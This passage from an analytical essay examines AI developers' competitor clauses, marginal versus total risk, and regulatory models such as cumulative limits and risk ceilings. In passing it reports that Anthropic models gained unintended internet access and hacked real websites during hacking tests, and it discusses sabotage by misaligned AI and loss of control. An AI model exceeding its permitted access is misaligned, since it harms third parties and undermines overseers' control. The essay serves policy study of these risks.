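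The July 2026 version, the fourth revision since the rewrite, sets out when Anthropic would do more. Two commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying its own model if necessary. A third commitment applies to all models. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a release to do so.

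Under these commitments, Anthropic needs good evidence about its rivals before the stricter duties apply, so the weaker ones apply when it does not know how careful its rivals are. Under the 2024 clause, by contrast, it had to keep its safeguards unless it had some reason to believe that a rival was less careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack information about its rivals and will have to use its judgement. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

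There is no known case of a developer invoking one of these clauses. Anthropic replaced its clause without using it, and wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment. In 2026 it instead required stronger safeguards for Astra, the first model it designated Critical for hacking, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's clause may change, because the company said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Outsiders might find it harder to notice a change at Google DeepMind, because the passages that Williams and colleagues quote from its framework include no promise to announce one.

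### What a developer would have to show

A developer that wants to match a rival's weaker safeguards has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that its safeguards really are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that the companies do not explain in their frameworks how they would establish any of this.

Developers struggle to judge the risk of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in 2025, it had not determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that called for them. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not good enough to show that it is high. A cautious developer adds safeguards when it is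 unsure about its own model, but under a competitor clause it could remove them because it is unsure about a rival's.

A developer that relies on a rival's model cards and press releases may see exaggerated or incomplete results, or scores it cannot compare with its own. Mistakes also become more likely as the number of rivals grows. If a developer checks five rival models that are all below the threshold, and each check has an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding that the model has reached it, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). One false alarm is enough to justify using the clause. Companies can reduce such errors by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

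Judging a rival's safeguards from outside is harder still. A tester who gets a dangerous answer from a hosted model can't see whether the company has flagged the account and will close it an hour later. Companies keep some measures secret for security or commercial reasons, and different techniques can give equivalent protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate their own safeguards, let alone anyone else's. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. It is difficult to see how the company could "rigorously confirm" that a hosted rival's safeguards were weaker.

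Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download one and check how easily its refusals can be removed. If open models continue to trail hosted ones by four to seven months at hacking, one will usually reach a given threshold within a year of the best hosted model. It cannot have comparable safeguards, because its developer can't monitor or restrict its users. OpenAI could then confirm the facts it needs for almost every threshold, and a clause meant for exceptional cases would apply most of the time. Requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival would not help much, because nearly any filter on a hosted service is more protective than none.

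The remaining requirement is that total risk must not rise meaningfully. OpenAI puts no number on "meaningfully", and Anthropic's old clause gave none for a "small" increase. The developer would also have to work out which safeguards it could relax, and by how much, without raising risk too far. For misuse, that depends on the same three conditions as publishing weights: attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. For accidents and loss of control, relaxing safeguards would add harm even if the rival's model were a perfect substitute.

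Errors in these judgements are unlikely to cancel out, because a company under commercial pressure has reason to overrate its own protections and underrate its rivals'. Either mistake makes lowering its safeguards look safer than it is.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's case for dropping its unilateral commitments is stronger than the claim that one more careless developer makes little difference. Its old policy aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whether or not other developers did the same, but the risk to the world depends on all developers. If one stops to build better safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The one that stopped falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence what happens next, so stopping may make the world less safe.

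Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers are racing to build a very powerful system and that the outcome depends on who gets there first. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if the careful one does and 10% if the careless one does. They are evenly matched, so the overall risk is 7.5%. By pausing to improve its safeguards, the careful developer could cut its own figure to 3%, but its chance of finishing first would drop from 50% to 20%. The overall risk would then be:

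0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.6%

Here the pause raises the overall risk, even though it makes the careful developer's own system safer. It would reduce that risk only if the developer kept at least a 36% chance of finishing first.

Anthropic gives three reasons why it expects to face this kind of choice. Because of the zone of ambiguity, it cannot offer governments and other companies clear proof of danger when a model nears a threshold. The political climate has shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and federal policymakers have shown little interest in safety rules. One company may also be unable to achieve some protections alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher safeguards so loosely that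 it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The old commitments may also have discouraged honesty. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger a pause, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. The escape clause did not solve this. Williams and Freund point out that a company planning to use it would have had an incentive to understate its marginal risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic can acknowledge that a model is dangerous and still proceed, as long as it explains its reasoning in a public Risk Report.

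One assumption behind the argument is that a pause would not change the careless developer's behaviour. If pausing alarmed governments enough that new rules cut that developer's figure from 10% to 8%, the overall risk would be 7%, and the pause would have been the right choice. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted action, whereas a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable while defending a release will not get the same reaction. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused.

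The other assumption is that the developer making the argument is the careful one. Every company in a race can believe this about itself. If both developers in the example believe it, neither pauses, and each cites the other as its reason. To know which was right, outsiders would have to compare the two developers' safeguards, and they have even less information than the companies do.

### Who sets the standard

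Williams and colleagues object that a competitor clause lets the least responsible company set the standard for everyone. If one company abandons a safeguard, others may quickly follow to avoid losing customers, unless a government intervenes. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival limits this effect. Suppose five hosted services each let through 1% of dangerous requests, and one of them cuts costs and starts letting through 20%. If the other four follow a clause like OpenAI's, they can let through up to 19%. The worst service would be no worse, but the other four could let through nineteen times the share of dangerous requests they did before.

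Anthropic's new policy no longer has a clause of this kind, but a competitor's weak safeguards can still reduce what the policy requires. Anthropic commits to matching other companies' protections only if every competitor with a highly capable model has strong ones. Otherwise, it would still keep its existing safeguards and try to match any rival's improvements where feasible.

The commercial pressure to follow the worst company may be weaker than this suggests. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, help a company shape future regulation and protect it after an accident. OpenAI said in November 2026 that pausing some of its work earlier in the year had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, so at least one company has been willing to accept this for a time. That month its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that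 developers would commit not to cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Such proposals are evidence that companies would rather move together and do not expect to hold back alone for long.

The change also damaged trust in Anthropic. Many people had understood its promise to pause as binding, and Williams and Freund say that the company failed to correct them. The escape clause in a footnote had in principle made all of its commitments conditional. Some people now have less confidence in the new commitments too. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without adopting the new transparency measures.

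Williams and Freund, who had worked on the 2025 brief that criticised competitor clauses, disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it after a closer look. They agreed that the collective-action problem is real and thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises Anthropic would not follow in practice. They also gave the company credit for leaving its existing safeguards in place. But it still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and they thought it could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of investment in safety.

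Williams and Freund's most pointed criticism follows from Anthropic's own reasoning. If being careful alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage, the remedy is regulation that applies to all companies. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, thinks sufficient regulation looks unlikely. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic should then push harder for it, and that its efforts seemed weaker than its argument called for. They concluded that whether the new policy does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

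### Harm that others would have caused anyway

Some critics think the argument is wrong even when its forecast is right. They compare AI developers to laboratories that experiment on dangerous viruses. If poor security gave one laboratory a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, they argue, learning that another laboratory was just as careless would not justify carrying on.

A correct marginal-risk calculation does not excuse the laboratory either, because the risk of accidents, like the risk of losing control, grows with each careless operator. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting at least one pandemic, and two together have a 21.4% chance. Biosecurity experts sometimes accept that one more laboratory adds little risk if several already work with the same virus, but Williams and colleagues note that those laboratories operate under strict oversight. The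 laboratory analogy is a good objection to a developer that points to a reckless rival to excuse its own risk of accidents, but it is less effective against the idea of marginal risk itself.

The harder cases are those in which another developer really does add little. Some critics reason that, with between three and ten leading AI developers, each must account for somewhere between a third and a tenth of the total risk. One reply uses deliberately bleak numbers to show why this does not follow. Suppose each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone, and only a 10% chance of making that system safe. The first system to reach that level decides the outcome, because a safe one would prevent dangerous ones from arising later. With n developers, the chance of catastrophe is:

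(1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9

The probability of catastrophe is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three. The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, about 3% of the total, because catastrophe was already so likely without it.

This corrects the critics' arithmetic but doesn't make anyone's conduct look better. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would lower the risk by less than three points, although withdrawal by all three would lower it by 89. The calculation also ignores how competition affects safety. If the third developer's entry made all three hurry, so that each had only a 5% chance of making its system safe, the total risk would rise to 94.2%, and that entry would have added nearly eight points.

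Anthropic's argument corresponds to giving the third developer a better chance of making its system safe. If that chance is 50% while the other two still have 10%, and all three are equally likely to be first, the risk falls from 86.4% to about 76%. The newcomer's marginal risk is then negative, as it would be for any chance of success above about 19%. On these assumptions a careful developer is right to join the race, but to justify joining, it has to show that it is substantially more likely than its rivals to succeed, not just that they are reckless.

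Courts have faced cases in which no single defendant could have prevented the harm. In the earlier example, the worker at five asbestos mines would have escaped cancer only if at least four owners had protected him. If courts always applied the "but for" test, each owner's legal risk would shrink as the others became more careless, and the worker would have no claim against anyone. Courts that relax the test avoid this result.

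Williams and colleagues think that similar reasoning could apply to AI developers when several models contribute to harming the same person, for example by helping someone make fake sexual images of that person. A developer that lowered its safeguards might be especially exposed to liability, because introducing them showed that it recognised the risk, and it could hardly argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. If OpenAI announced an adjustment, as it has promised to, the announcement would add to the evidence against it. A company that lowered its safeguards quietly would leave less of a record, which gives companies a reason to avoid the openness that makes such clauses more defensible.

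The comparison with asbestos is limited because the mine owners employed the worker and exposed him directly, whereas a criminal usually stands between an AI developer and the victim. Williams and colleagues call liability a real risk in principle but do not attempt a full legal analysis. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards. Asianet Newsable reports that the suit cites the July attack on Hugging Face as one of its grounds. The case could help establish what courts expect of developers, though the reported allegations do not concern a competitor clause.

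### What the EU allows

The EU has partly decided which comparisons with competitors are acceptable. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details the AI Act's requirements for developers of general-purpose models. The Code distinguishes between security measures, which protect a model from theft, and safety measures, such as refusals and misuse filters.

On security, Williams and colleagues think the Code appears to let developers assess their risk relative to open models. A thief who steals a model's weights gains little if an equally capable model is free to download. Developers can check this comparison by testing the open model themselves.

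On safety, they found it less clear whether the Code permits comparisons with competitors. Their reading carries some weight because one of them, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the Code as a vice-chair. The argument from theft is also hard to apply to safety measures, because these protect ordinary users as well as limit attackers. Users of a hosted service lose protection when it removes its checks on bad medical advice, even if an open model already gives such advice.

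A developer that weakened its misuse filters because a hosted rival had done so would therefore be in an uncertain legal position in the EU. Google DeepMind's security clause is closer to what the Code seems to allow, but its phrase "publicly available models" could include hosted models as well as open ones. A clause in a voluntary framework also would not override the law. Anthropic deals with its legal obligations in separate documents, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit EU and California requirements.

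## Rules that keep the total risk in view

Even if every developer applied the marginal-risk test honestly, the total risk could grow, as it did over the twelve releases in the earlier example. Critics and developers have proposed several corrections. The mildest would only change what developers publish, while the strictest would let a regulator block releases once the total reached a limit.

### Reporting both kinds of risk

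If a developer publishes its absolute risk next to its marginal risk, readers can see when a model adds little to a danger that is already large. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all public models, and any internal model that Anthropic thinks poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each kind of risk, Anthropic estimates how much remains after its safeguards and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

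Anthropic has extra duties if it concludes that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

Relying on marginal risk can also change the approval process. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. This gives a veto to the trust's members, who have no financial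 stake in Anthropic.

But Anthropic decides for itself whether the industry-wide risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role. It rated every risk low or very low in its February and August 2026 reports, so by its own assessment it did not need the stricter process.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the new policy, defines marginal risk as the risk Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. This baseline excludes Anthropic's earlier models, so the company cannot use one release to justify the next. The report defines "absolute" risk, unusually, as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is closer to total risk than to the risk from one company's models, and it suits the problem of accumulation well. In the earlier example of four developers, the first could truthfully say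 that withholding its models would prevent only 7 successful attacks. If it had to assume that all four behaved as it did, it would report a number closer to 177.

### What Anthropic reported in 2026

The table shows Anthropic's ratings. The August ratings for weapons come from a summary in *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi, who gives one rating for both kinds of weapon.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
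|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI that automates research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible |

In February, Anthropic based its ratings for novel weapons and automated research mainly on what its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do. The rating for known weapons depended instead on safeguards, especially filters that block dangerous conversations, because the model had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry.

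The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some of those filters did not run on contractor chats for eleven months, a gap Anthropic disclosed in August. According to thezvi, about 50,000 people took part in these chats, which skipped the filters because they were labeled "internal use". In the same part of the report, Anthropic changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". A comparison with competitors' models would not have exposed this gap, because it was in Anthropic's own safeguards.

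Anthropic raised its rating for sabotage because of incidents during hacking tests. Its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. thezvi points out that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. Anthropic later explained that the higher rating reflected increased uncertainty.

The outside reviewers mostly agreed with the ratings but not with the arguments for them. METR reviewed the February section on automated research and accepted that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it accepted the conclusion because of later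 evidence, including its own tests of the model.

The August dispute was about Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is probably explained by automation. Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but said that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the threshold.

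Readers cannot check this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. For an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication of that review, although it redacted nothing. Its policy requires a full external review only if a report covers "highly capable" models and is heavily redacted, or if the trust asks for one. The trust had not asked for one in August.

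The ratings also have no numbers attached. As thezvi notes, it is unclear what separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", so nobody can add the ratings up or compare them with another company's. The reports leave hacking out of their core risks, although public models have advanced most clearly in that area.

Publishing both figures would not have blocked any of the twelve releases. After the last one, the developer would have reported that the release added 3 points and that the success rate was now nine times the starting rate. The extra control group would have made the trials more expensive, but governments would have learned of the increase.

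### A fixed baseline year

A regulator could also require developers to compare every release with the same baseline year. If the twelve releases had faced the same 25% limit, always measured from the starting rate of 2%, the first would have passed at 2.4% and the second would have failed at 2.88%. Anthropic's 2023 footnote works this way for one threshold.

The main drawback is that the rule can block a release that adds almost no risk. Suppose a foreign developer that ignores the rule publishes a model with a 3% success rate. A developer that follows the rule then builds an equivalent model. Its rate is 50% above the baseline, so the rule blocks it, even though attackers can already download the foreign one. Blocking it makes hardly anyone safer and denies the model to legitimate users who can't use the foreign one.

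The baseline also becomes harder to recreate over time. Researchers can still download the open-weight models of 2023, but companies retire old hosted models and search engines have added AI answers. By 2030, a control group without modern AI would consist largely of people who are used to working with it. They might do worse without it than people did in 2023, which would make the trial exaggerate the uplift. Choosing a baseline year also means accepting every increase in risk before that year.

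### No worse than what exists

A European principle requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones, so it needs no reference year. Railway engineers call it GAMAB, short for a French phrase meaning "overall at least as good", and the safety standard EN 50126 describes it. Because the principle applies to overall safety, engineers can accept a higher risk of one kind of accident if they reduce the risk of another by at least as much.

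GAMAB uses a moving baseline, as the marginal-risk test often does, but it allows no increase in risk, so the twelfth system can be no worse than the first. Applied to AI misuse, GAMAB would let developers publish near-copies of existing models, even where a fixed baseline might block them. It would also have stopped the first of the twelve releases at 2.4%, along with any benefits of that model. New trains are usually both faster and safer, but a model that gives researchers better laboratory advice may also give attackers better advice.

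The rule also doesn't limit the number of systems. Two equally safe railway lines will have more accidents in total than one if they carry more trains. Ten AI systems that are each as likely to escape control as the first would together pose nearly ten times the risk.

GAMAB also requires good measurements. Railways have long accident records, but a developer would have to show that its new model does not help attackers more than the previous one. If a regulator accepted a trial the size of the Cambridge one and treated "no significant difference" as "no worse", all twelve releases would probably pass.

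Something similar happened with medical devices in the United States. Through a process called 510(k), after a section of a 1976 law, a manufacturer could avoid full approval by showing that a new device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market when the law took effect. That baseline was nearly fixed, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also let manufacturers compare new devices with ones it had cleared in this way, so the baseline moved forward with each clearance.

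The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the 510(k) process in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). It noted that nobody had systematically assessed the safety and effectiveness of the devices on the market in 1976, so a chain of comparisons leading back to them could not establish that a new device was safe. It concluded that 510(k) could not become a real evaluation of safety while the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device, and it advised the FDA to replace the process. It did not claim that the devices already in use were generally unsafe.

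Such a chain can be long. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, in 2005 without a clinical trial. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predecessors in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013 and found 95 devices going back more than five decades. DePuy had recalled the implant in 2010, after data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

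If a new device used different technology, the manufacturer was supposed to show that it was as safe and effective as the old one, which is close to the GAMAB requirement. But reviewers usually made the comparison without new clinical trials, so they could miss a small decline in safety at each step. The FDA kept the process despite the Institute's advice. It clears roughly 3,000 devices a year this way, and requiring full trials for all of them would delay many useful ones.

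### A limit on the sum of increases

The US Clean Air Act limits accumulation directly. In areas where the air already meets national standards, the law sets a baseline concentration, broadly the level of pollution when a company first applies to build a large new source there. It then limits the total rise above that level, whoever causes it. The yearly average for sulphur dioxide may rise by 20 micrograms per cubic metre in most such areas, but by only 2 in the largest national parks. Pollution may not exceed the national standard, even if the area has not used up its allowance.

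A power station that would add 1 microgram can therefore get a permit where earlier projects have used 5 of the 20, but not where they have used 19.5. The marginal-risk test would give both power stations the same result. If the twelve releases had shared a total allowance of 2 percentage points, the fourth would have failed because the first three had already used almost 1.5.

Regulators can weaken a cumulative limit by exempting small contributions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to let applicants skip the analysis of combined pollution from fine particles if their own contribution fell below a set level. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down those exemptions after the EPA conceded that they left permit authorities no discretion to look further when a small addition might still break the limit. An AI rule that exempted every release below 0.5 points would have a similar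 flaw, and it would exempt the first two of the twelve releases.

A regulator could instead limit how much the success rate rises each year. Suppose the developers publish four of the twelve models each year and the limit is 0.5 percentage points. The first release adds 0.4 points, so no other release in the first year would pass. After three years the success rate would be at most 3.5%, compared with 17.8% without the limit. Defenders would have more time to fix software or to check orders for dangerous DNA. But the success rate could still reach 12% after twenty years, so this limit only delays the problem unless the regulator also limits the total.

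The regulator also has to divide the allowance among developers. States in the US mostly give permits to whoever applies first. For AI, this would reward developers for releasing models before they had finished their safety tests. Equal shares would be fairer to slower companies, but a company could waste its share on a model few people want. The regulator could instead favour the releases with the greatest public benefit, but it would then have to judge whether a coding model is worth more than a medical one.

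When a company closes an old plant, the reduction in air pollution can free up part of the allowance for new ones. An open-weight release uses up its allowance permanently unless better defences lower attackers' success rate. Regulators could encourage such defences by adapting a rule from air pollution law. In areas that already fail the national standards, a company can build a large new source only if it obtains at least equal reductions from existing ones. Similarly, a regulator could require a developer to pay for DNA screening or security fixes that prevent at least as many attacks as its model is expected to add. Both numbers would be estimates, whereas power station operators can measure their emissions.

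### A ceiling on absolute risk

A regulator applying a ceiling only has to judge whether the total risk is too high, so it does not have to subtract a baseline. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare limits on risk with the capability thresholds that developers use now. They think risk limits are better founded, because a limit directly specifies how much harm is too much, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that developers define an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. They also argue that regulators, rather than companies, are the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level.

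Their proposal is compatible with marginal risk. One of their examples is a limit on how much an AI system may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage, and that increase could be measured against any baseline. The limit would account for total risk only if the regulator applied it to the risk itself or to the increase since a fixed date.

Anthropic's estimate for novel biological weapons, as thezvi describes it, shows how uncertain such calculations can be. Anthropic put the chance that a given threat actor attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that the weapon is then used within a decade at 5% to 20%. With ten such actors, the chance of a catastrophe per decade is roughly:

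lowest: 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000

highest: 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, or 1 in 50

These match the ends of the range that thezvi reports, although the number of actors is inferred from the arithmetic. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. If the ceiling were 1 in 1,000 per decade, nobody could tell whether the risk was above or below it. thezvi also thinks the true figure could be above the range, even without AI.

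Capability thresholds are easier to test, but developers can redefine them. Anthropic had reasons for changing its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons between its two reports, but thezvi expects companies to adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A regulator could reduce this temptation by setting the threshold itself and requiring public notice before any change.

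A ceiling on each model's risk does not limit the total either. With ten independent models, a regulator would have to limit each to about 0.1% to hold the total chance of a loss-of-control event to 1%. EN 50126, the standard that describes GAMAB, also includes a German rule that gives each system a small share of the total risk. The rule starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and lets a new transport system add at most 1 in 100,000. That is a twentieth of the natural rate, because people are exposed to many technical systems at once. An AI regulator would have to guess how many dangerous models there will be, and if it guessed too low, each developer's share would shrink.

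Like a fixed baseline, a ceiling can block a release that adds almost no risk. If public models have already pushed the risk above the limit, a near-copy of one fails too. A company that applies a ceiling only to itself also faces the collective-action problem that led Anthropic to abandon its earlier commitments. Both objections would be weaker if all developers had to obey the same limit. Anthropic's policy describes third-party governance of all relevant developers as probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice.

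### A public body that tracks the total

All these rules depend on someone measuring the combined risk. Each developer knows much more about its own model than about the others, and has little reason to pay for a study of the whole industry. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI already test models from several companies, but mostly to learn what they can do. To estimate the combined risk, a public body would also need to know how many people attempt attacks, which tools they use and how well defences work.

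The body could begin by running the same uplift trial every year, always comparing the best public models with the tools of a fixed year. In the example of twelve releases over three years, the approximation used earlier implies that the trial would need about 1,000 people per group to detect the rise after the first year, 180 after the second and 52 after the third. A small yearly trial would therefore give its clearest warning only after the success rate had risen several times over. The body could get earlier warnings from easier tasks, benchmarks and reports of real attacks, although these measure risk less directly.

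A government agency with legal powers could also see evidence that companies hide from readers and share only with reviewers they choose. METR needed Anthropic's agreement to get access and had to accept Anthropic's redactions. An agency might have to keep similar information secret, but it could use that information to decide whether a limit had been reached. It would need staff who understand the most advanced models, and companies can usually pay such people more. It might also come to rely on the companies for test results, or become reluctant to block a popular release.

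Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now supports giving regulators some of this power. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess risks before training new frontier models or deploying them internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risks unacceptable.

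Regulators would still have to decide whether "unacceptable" refers to the risk of one model, the risk it adds, or the total risk. If they chose the total, foreign models would count towards it. A US agency could stop Meta from publishing its next model but not DeepSeek, and each new DeepSeek model could reduce the risk still allowed for American developers. Anthropic's policy asks countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.
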